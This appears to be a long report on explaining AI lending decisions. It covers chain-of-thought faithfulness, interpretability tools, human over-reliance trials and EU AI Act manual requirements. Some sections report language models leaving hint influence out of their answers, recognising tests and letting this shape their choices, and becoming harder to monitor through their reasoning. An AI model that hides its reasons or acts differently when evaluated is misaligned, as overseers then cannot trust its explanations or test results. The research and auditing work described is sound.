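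The figures above concern the reasoning trace, which many banks never see. When Young searched traces and final answers separately for keywords, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer:

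| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information, but the prompts could also explain the omissions. *Lie to Me* told the models to select exactly one answer, and an answer of little more than a letter would leave out every reason, including the good ones. The bank would have to ask explicitly for all the reasons before it could treat an omission as suspicious.

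Even a trace that mentions everything may not have produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting Claude models' traces short or inserting mistakes, and checking whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the trace much more for some tasks than for others. If the recommendation stays the same after the bank deletes half of the trace, that half wasn't needed to reach it. The bank can run this test only on a model whose trace it can edit, which usually means an open-weight one.

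### Whether self-explanations help predict behaviour

Hint experiments can only show that an explanation left something out, and they require models whose answers can be swayed by hints. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) consider this failure increasingly uncommon. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Young's hints still changed a third of the answers, but the hints were unusually blunt and none of the models came from Anthropic or Google.

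Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on fooling the model. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. They gave a model a description of a person, for instance a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. A second model then had to predict the first model's answer for another real record that differed in at most two features. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

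$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and Acc is the share of correct predictions. If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. A score of 100% means the explanations allow perfect prediction, and a negative score means they mislead the observer.

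Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of records about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped observers predict its behavior, with an NSG between 11% and 36.5%. The result also held when the observers read reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested predictions by human users as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

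This is the strongest evidence for self-explanations, but it doesn't establish that the models have much special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the Gemma 3 models from 35.0% to 33.2%. Across the five families, explanations from another family's model provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining advantage of self-explanations was small but consistent, and it appeared even in the Gemma models, which write no reasoning trace that could have informed the explanation.

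The average also hides bad cases. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one traffic dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Someone who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that sex affected the decision.

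Explanations for ethical dilemmas were the least useful, with an NSG of 6%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. In the income data, misleading explanations were more frequent when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, and weren't hiding a bias. The bank still has to test for bias separately, as the traffic example shows.

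Qwen3-32B gave inconsistent answers to the same questions, which limited how well any explanation could help an observer predict them. Even an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have reached an NSG of only 77.8%. The measured score was 35.6%, so better explanations could still raise it considerably.

The mathematical results on informative explanations concerned what an explanation rules out with certainty. Mayne and colleagues instead measured how much an explanation improves a guess on average, which suits a risk team that handles thousands of loans and can tolerate some errors. They warn that an average may not be enough where a single failure is serious. Their results also may not extend to a long credit memo, because the models they tested had no clear incentive to mislead and the tasks had yes-or-no answers.

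### Do white-box tools do better?

Looking inside a model is an alternative to relying on the reasons it gives, which may be false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps when the model's explanations are true, false or absent. They trained 720 copies of a small open-weight model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or safety policies according to hidden rules. Each input had ten labelled fields, and each rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of them. Some copies learned to give the true rule as their reason, others learned to cite a false rule based on different fields, and the rest learned to give no reason.

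A language model acting as an analyst received ten random inputs and the decisions that the model under study had made on them. It inferred a rule, which a second language model applied to 90 new inputs. The researchers then repeated the exercise, giving the analyst either the studied model's stated reasons or the output of one white-box tool for the same ten inputs. The tools included gradients and relevance patching, which refines the gradient method. Another was the logit lens, which translates the activity in each layer of the model into words. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits this activity into thousands of features, each meant to represent a recognisable concept, and circuit tracing, which follows the influence of such features through the model.

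The table gives the percentage of the new decisions that the analyst predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No reasons trained | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | **81.8** | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | **79.7** | 79.4 | **78.7** |
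| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for its reasons worked better than any white-box tool when those reasons were true. When they were false or absent, only gradients and relevance patching consistently improved the predictions. False reasons lowered accuracy by only about two points, presumably because the analyst could compare them with ten real decisions.

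Zhong and colleagues also investigated why the other tools failed, by checking what determined the importance that each tool gave to a field. For relevance patching, more than half of the variation depended on whether the field was part of the hidden rule. For the logit lens, about 2% depended on this, and 47% depended on which field it was. The logit lens detected that the model was processing the colour of a car, whether or not colour affected the decision.

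They also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can add. Let D be the decisions that the analyst has seen, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's decision on it and W the tool's output. Then the best achievable accuracy rises by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where I is the information that W adds about Y for someone who already has the rest. If the explanation states the rule completely, I is 0 and the tool can't improve anything. This is why an experiment has to control what the model says about itself. Otherwise a white-box tool may get the credit for something that the researchers could have learned by asking.

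A method that needs no internal access did about as well as gradients. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and took a majority vote among those trees. Its accuracy was 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. Its advantage came from using the fact that the hidden rule was a tree. A provider that discloses what kind of rule its system follows can therefore help the bank as much as one that discloses gradients, at least in an experiment this simple.

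The experiment favoured the tools in some ways, since it used a small model, labelled fields and short rules. Even so, when the rule used four fields, every method was right only 57–61% of the time, little better than guessing. Relevance patching helped most when the analyst had few decisions to learn from. With three decisions instead of ten, it led by about ten points, and its lead shrank as the number of decisions grew. A bank that can send thousands of queries should expect a smaller benefit from internal access than these figures suggest.

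### SHAP inside a language model

SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, can also divide it among a language model's internal features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tried this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into 32,768 features. They trained simple classifiers to tell from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP and two gradient-based methods to calculate how much each feature contributed. Then they changed the features inside the language model and measured whether it became more likely to continue with "wonderful" or with "awful".

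For the more flexible classifier, the three methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. But SHAP's ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the measured effects, and SHAP didn't reliably identify whether a feature pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". A risk team that saw the methods agree would have been far too confident in their rankings.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the methods ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, the figure was 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This weakness would matter to an applicant whose problem is something missing from her file, such as proof of employment.

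The poor match between the SHAP values and the measured effects may be partly due to the classifiers. SHAP explained these separate classifiers, which classified only three-quarters of the reviews correctly, while the effects were measured on the language model itself. If the classifiers used features that the language model didn't, even exact SHAP values would match the effects badly.

### Translating internal activity into text

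Researchers at Anthropic have had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to turn a list of internal numbers into a description and the other to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewarded recovered numbers that were closer to the originals, so the description had to contain information about them. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test, though this didn't appear in what it wrote.

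However, the training does not directly reward true or readable sentences. A description could contain enough information to recover the numbers and still include a false statement, so the bank's original problem with convincing explanations also applies to these descriptions. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods.

Other tools read out single concepts instead of sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one of these tools by sorting a model's internal activity into groups and discarding the groups that produced poor readings. The new version found the intermediate ideas that a model used in its reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

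In December 2026 Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team no longer concentrates on understanding models completely. Explaining a model's mechanisms in full has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, away from complete reverse-engineering and towards practical problems.

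Lindsey considers the work urgent because written reasoning may be becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from AISI's pre-release tests of models that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A procedure that relies on reading a model's reasoning may therefore work for the model a bank uses today but fail for its successor.

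### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who has the model's weights can search far more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and can retrain it slightly to see whether harmful abilities reappear. Information about the training data and the provider's own tests also helps the auditor decide where to look.

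*Pando* supports only part of this case. Access to gradients helped, particularly when the model's explanations were false, but three of the best-known methods for reading a model's internal activity gave no reliable benefit. The experiment didn't test the search for failures or the retraining, so it isn't evidence against them. Its queries were also random. A capable auditor would choose each query based on earlier answers and might need the internal tools less.

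Providers have commercial and security reasons to withhold access. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without paying, remove its safeguards or sell it. A competitor can train its own model on detailed reasoning traces. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it said it hid the raw traces partly for user experience and competitive advantage. It also wanted to keep the traces useful for monitoring. If customers read them, the company would have a motive to train the model to write more presentable ones, which could remove the signs of misbehaviour that a monitor looks for.

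These are good reasons not to send every customer the weights, but weaker reasons to refuse all inspection. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors run their tools on the provider's computers or work at a secure site under contract. The provider could also run relevance patching itself and return one number per field. The bank would have to trust the provider's calculation, so an independent auditor should check a sample. Few banks have staff who could use the weights anyway, and most would gain more from an auditor's report and the right to log every answer.

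### Models that recognise a test

Even with white-box access, a model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test. In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show that the results were wrong, because the model may not have acted on the possibility.

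Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring the effect. Its investigators examined the model's internal activity for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic's documentation gives little idea of how the behaviour changed, or by how much, an objection cheema (2026) raises in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Readers can't correct the published results for the effect without knowing whether the model behaved better or worse than usual.

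The same doubt applies to any test result in a provider's manual, including how often a model's explanations mention a planted hint. It is probably smaller for loan applications than for audits that tempt a model to misbehave, because an ordinary application looks less like a test. The bank can reduce it further by testing with past applications, with the personal details changed, instead of invented ones. After launch, it can rerun a random sample of real cases with one fact altered and compare the results with those in the manual.

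## Trials with the people who use explanations

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help a loan officer make better lending decisions. The officer may misread it, ignore it, or assume the model is reliable just because there is an explanation. To find out whether explanations help, researchers ask people to decide cases with known answers, both with and without explanations, and count the correct decisions.

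### Measuring over-reliance

In the standard design, three groups of people decide the same cases. One group works alone, another sees a model's advice, and the third sees the advice with an explanation. Some of the advice has to be wrong so that researchers can test whether people notice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, describes over-reliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output. The opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, is under-reliance.

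Suppose a bank runs such a trial with 100 old loan applications, and the model's advice is right for 80 of them. The figures in the table are invented.

| | No AI | Advice | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | – | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | – | 12 | 16 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 76 | 80 |
| Over-reliance | – | 60% | 80% |

The explanations raise correct decisions from 76 to 80 per 100, but they don't make the officers better at telling right advice from wrong. The officers follow more of both, which increases correct decisions only because the model is usually right. If it were right half the time and the officers followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the explanations would reduce correct decisions from 62.5 to 57.5 per 100.

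*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on advice that an AI system based on several kinds of data. People who saw only the overall advice followed it when it was right or overrode it when it was wrong in 61.8% of trials. Written explanations raised this to 63.9%, and adding separate advice for each kind of data raised it to 66.9%. With these additions, people followed the advice more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. The published override rates imply that the advice was right about 75% of the time, so always following it would have been correct more often than any group was.

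A trial that includes only correct advice can't detect over-reliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made diagnoses more accurate, but all the advice was correct, so trusting it more could only help. Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can overstate over-reliance, because they might have made the same mistake alone. Some researchers therefore ask people for a decision before and after showing them the advice, and count how often they switch.

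### Clinicians and a biased model

In a 2023 randomised trial in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect people from a bad model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases alone and six with a model's advice, and half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

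For three of the six cases, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased. One of these models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. That model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

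| Model | Accuracy with advice | Accuracy with advice and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, and the heat maps recovered about two of those, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped modestly, but they did not undo the damage. They correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. To benefit, though, a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area was bone, connect it with age and conclude that the model's advice was worthless.

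Later medical studies mostly find that advice has a larger effect than explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and it might have come from seeing the scans again, because the surgeons worked through the conditions in order. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

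In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They also tended to be more confident with the aid, whether or not its suggestion was correct.

Other results are more favourable. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that people without medical training judged radiology reports more accurately when they had explanations. Lay readers may have more to learn from an explanation than a neurosurgeon does. The healthcare review also warns of over-reliance when explanations are very reassuring or people are short of time, and a loan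 officer may face both conditions.

### What happens on average

Because individual trials differ in many ways, researchers also pool their results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average performances divided by the spread among individuals. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

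Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered far more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which people alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI alone with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. For pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations are least likely to help the officers who most need the model.

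Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from them. As before, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

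The 2026 finding doesn't overturn the 2024 one. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. The 2026 analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis, which covered mostly traditional AI, is the better guide for a bank that uses credit scores. The 2026 analysis is more relevant to a bank whose language model writes a paragraph of reasons.

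### Lending, fraud and hiring

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people online to accept or reject eight loan requests. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI's advice, and the rest saw the advice along with similar past cases, feature contributions, rules or counterfactuals. Feature contributions, which SHAP produces, did not make people more accurate than other forms of AI help. Counterfactuals improved accuracy and increased reliance on the AI when its advice was correct, although people found them harder to understand. Each of the six groups had only about 48 people, and the participants were not loan officers.

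*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in conditions closer to real work. In the study, 37 analysts, some of them fraud specialists, completed 3,735 reviews of cases involving fraud, credit and other risks. Each case came with the model's score and either no explanation or one of eight versions of SHAP, which differed in how they filled in the features treated as unknown. No version reliably made the analysts more accurate or faster on difficult cases, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

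Several versions did make the analysts more confident. The conditional version, which averages over people who share the known features, had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of reporting higher confidence by 1.58. An analyst with an even chance of reporting high confidence would then have a 61% chance. Faithfulness scores, of the kind researchers use to rank inspection tools, did not predict which explanations the analysts found clear. A risk team therefore can't use a faithfulness benchmark to choose a display for its officers, and the officers' satisfaction isn't evidence that the display works. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) reports that underwriters and consumers preferred the explanations of a specially trained language model, but this doesn't show that underwriters will make fewer bad loans.

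The largest experiment with professionals tested whether they would resist a discriminatory model. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a money-lending game or done timed arithmetic, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

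About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told users which model they had. The screen also displayed a grade for each characteristic, based on LIME, so users of the discriminatory model could see men gain points for their gender and women lose them.

Participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. But participants did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than colleagues without AI, although most would have earned more by always following the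 model.

Because everyone with a model also saw the explanations, the experiment can't isolate the explanations' effect. It does show that disclosing discrimination on the screen is not enough to stop it. In interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the model. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research on public officials who trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. Officials who accept only advice they already agree with are unlikely to use an explanation to question it.

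*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) gives some reason for optimism. It compared six displays, including SHAP charts, LIME and anchors, for loan recommendations from biased models. The better people understood a display, the less they trusted the model, which is the right reaction to bias. But people were only rating their trust, and the professionals in Italy and Germany followed the advice even though they had been told about the bias.

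### When experts misread the tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, whose curves can be read directly. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, as happens when someone fills gaps in the data with the average, and this made the model's predictions jump at that age.

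Only four of the 11 data scientists questioned the jump. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared as the most important. This group was less confident in the model but no less confident in the explanations. Across the survey, about two-thirds considered the model ready for use. People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, which supports Rudin's case for readable models. However, the additive-model users weren't significantly more likely to voice suspicions about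 the data or the model.

Researchers make related mistakes in published studies. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business studies that used SHAP or LIME. In 75.4% of them, the researchers used the numbers to infer the direction of a feature's influence, and in 97.8% they inferred its strength. Some recommended policies on this basis. SHAP values and LIME weights describe only the model, so they are not evidence that such policies would work.

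*Explanation Navigator* (2026) examined how lay people interpret feature importance, counterfactuals and individual curves for a credit-limit application, and found that they also read more into these explanations than the explanations support. It uses conversation to try to correct these misreadings. Other researchers have drafted documents that warn readers in advance.

Better tools would solve only part of this problem. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line charts with highlighted regions that supposedly determined an AI's decision. The researchers had invented the decision rule, so they could make the highlighting 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. After 20 practice charts with feedback, each person predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more.

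People predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong rule afterwards. Improving an explanation's faithfulness from 70% to 100% may therefore help readers, but many will still not understand the model.

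### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods fail in ways that make them unsuitable for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both on held-back data from the same source as the training data (internal validation) and on data from elsewhere (external validation). They consider this a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

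The biased pneumonia model shows why this argument is appealing. Suppose a hospital tests the model on 200 patients over 80, of whom 60 have pneumonia. If the model flags all 200, the hospital can see the fault from the 140 false alarms without interpreting a heat map. The hospital can then reject the model before it affects any patient, instead of relying on tired clinicians to notice the problem individually.

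However, testing finds this fault only if someone separates the results by age, or if the test data differ from the training data. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" would have passed internal validation, but LIME revealed the fault. Explanations can therefore help developers find faults even if they don't help doctors decide. Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that developers should look for such faults systematically, since most of the data scientists they watched overlooked an obvious one.

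Validation also helps little when someone wants to contest a decision. If a credit model is right for 95% of applicants, a refused applicant still doesn't know whether she is among the other 5%. An explanation that cites a bankruptcy she never had gives her a specific error to correct. This can justify explaining refusals even if officers decide no better with explanations, but only if the explanation gives the real reason for the refusal. None of these trials measured how often an explanation helped someone overturn a mistaken decision.

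Babic and colleagues, whom the journalist Dave Pearson quotes, also think the enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare is overstated. But they accept that procedural fairness may sometimes justify choosing a less accurate but interpretable model. Lending is a plausible case, since applicants compete for loans that the bank can refuse.

An accurate model can still do harm if clinicians follow it when they shouldn't, and do no good if they ignore it. Besides testing the model alone, a hospital should therefore test it together with clinicians, using the display they will have in practice.

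### From written cases to daily work

Most of these trials used written cases, called vignettes, which let researchers show everyone the same patient and control when the advice is wrong. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that vignettes leave out nonverbal cues, a patient's history over time and clinical intuition. A loan officer at work can also phone an applicant about a strange figure or ask a colleague, and either might expose wrong advice that a trial participant could not check.

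Other differences could make results worse in daily work than in the trials. Half of the advice in Jabbour's trial came from biased models, whereas an officer may see hundreds of sound recommendations and stop checking before a bad one appears. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that their trial couldn't capture learning or changes in an organisation's habits. Officers might learn over several months when to distrust the model, but only if they find out how their decisions turned out. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they lacked this feedback. In lending, feedback takes years to arrive, and there is none for applicants the bank refused.

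A bank can run its own trial, though small benefits take many decisions to detect. With p as the average accuracy and d as the improvement, a common rule of thumb for the number of decisions needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 76% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs about 1,700 decisions with explanations and 1,700 without. For a rise from 76% to 77%, it needs nearly 29,000 of each. It needs more if a few officers make all the decisions, because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other.

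The bank could measure over-reliance during ordinary work by adding old applications to the officers' queue, each with a known outcome and deliberately wrong advice. It should tell the officers in general terms that it does this, and keep the test cases out of its live lending system so that they don't affect any customers.

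## Laws and standards: what the manuals must contain

The bank cannot run its own trial, set a cut-off or tell its officers when to distrust a score without facts that only the provider has. The EU AI Act is the most detailed law on which of these facts a provider must write down. Article 13 lists what must be in the instructions for use, the manual that goes to the bank. Article 11 and Annex IV list what must be in the technical documentation, the file that the provider keeps for the authorities. Neither list binds providers of credit models yet.

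### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). In its recitals, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the legislators explain that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were all late.

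| Date | Duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation of general-purpose models, such as large language models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

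Many banks may not receive an Article 13 manual even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. Because the date of the first sale counts, if the software firm sells its credit model to one lender in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to other banks for years without meeting the new requirements. The recital on this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so a provider might argue that retraining the model every year on new loans leaves the design unchanged. A bank that buys an exempt model should write the Article 13 list into its contract.

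Hospitals do not yet know which of the Act's duties will apply in full to some medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product-safety law already protects people at least as well as the Act does. It can then limit certain duties, including those in Article 13, for the medical devices concerned.

### The instructions for use, item by item

Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. Its third paragraph lists the minimum contents. The tables below use invented figures to show what the software firm's manual might say under each item. The weak entries all address the right topic, so they might satisfy someone with a checklist, but a loan officer couldn't use them.

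| Article 13(3) | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The provider's identity and contact details | "Contact your sales partner." | The firm's registered name and address, its authorised representative if it has one, and the e-mail address of the team that answers questions about scores. |
| (b)(i) Intended purpose | "Supports smarter lending." | "Ranks applicants for consumer loans of $1,000 to $30,000. Do not use it for mortgages, business loans or setting interest rates." |
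| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "95% accurate." | "We tested the model on 40,000 loans, of which 2,000 defaulted. A cut-off of 0.50 would have refused 60% of the borrowers who defaulted and 12% of those who repaid. Expect more errors if unemployment rises sharply." |
| (b)(iii) Circumstances that may create risks | "Use responsibly." | "The system treats a missing balance as $0. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and $14,000 in the account then scores 0.25 instead of 0.50." |

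The claim of 95% accuracy is weak because a model that approved everyone in this test would also be right 95% of the time. The model in the adequate entry would refuse 1,200 of the borrowers who defaulted and 4,560 of those who repaid. It is right for only 86.6% of the loans, but it is more useful because it would prevent most of the defaults. The bank can also calculate from the entry that about four in five of the people the model refuses would have repaid.

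The same item has to cover robustness and cybersecurity. The credit formula's manual could report that mistyping an income of $50,000 by 10% changes a score of 0.31 to between 0.29 and 0.33. It should also explain who can change the inputs or the model, and how the firm tested its protection against intruders.

| Article 13(3) | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(iv) What the system can do to explain its output, "where applicable" | "Includes explainable AI." | "Returns SHAP values with each score, in the marginal version, using all 2026 applicants as background data. The values do not show what would happen if an applicant changed one figure." |
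| (b)(v) Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | "Tested for bias." | "Wrongly refuses 12% of all borrowers who would repay, but 21% of those under 25. We had too few self-employed borrowers to give a figure." |
| (b)(vi) Input data, "when appropriate" | "Enter accurate data." | "Enter yearly income before tax, in thousands of dollars. Entering 50,000 instead of 50 produces a score of 1.00." |
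| (b)(vii) How to interpret the output, "where applicable" | "Higher scores mean lower risk." | "The score is a ranking, not a probability. Of the test borrowers who scored between 0.30 and 0.35, 80% repaid." |

The last entry lets the officer interpret a score of 0.31. An officer who took it for the probability of repayment would expect 69 in 100 applicants with that score to default, but in the test only 20 in 100 did. This figure comes only from people who had received a loan from some lender, so the manual should warn that refused applicants may repay less often.

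Group figures matter to the bank because it is responsible for discrimination in its own lending. A provider might use the words "when appropriate" to leave them out, though this would be hard to defend for credit scores. The new Article 4a lets a provider process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards, so the provider cannot simply reply that data protection law forbids it to hold the necessary data. The article gives a similar permission to deployers, so the bank could check for bias itself.

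| Article 13(3) | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| (c) Changes planned in advance, if any | "We continually improve the model." | "We retrain the model every January on the last three years of loans. The inputs stay the same, but an applicant's score can change by up to 0.05." |
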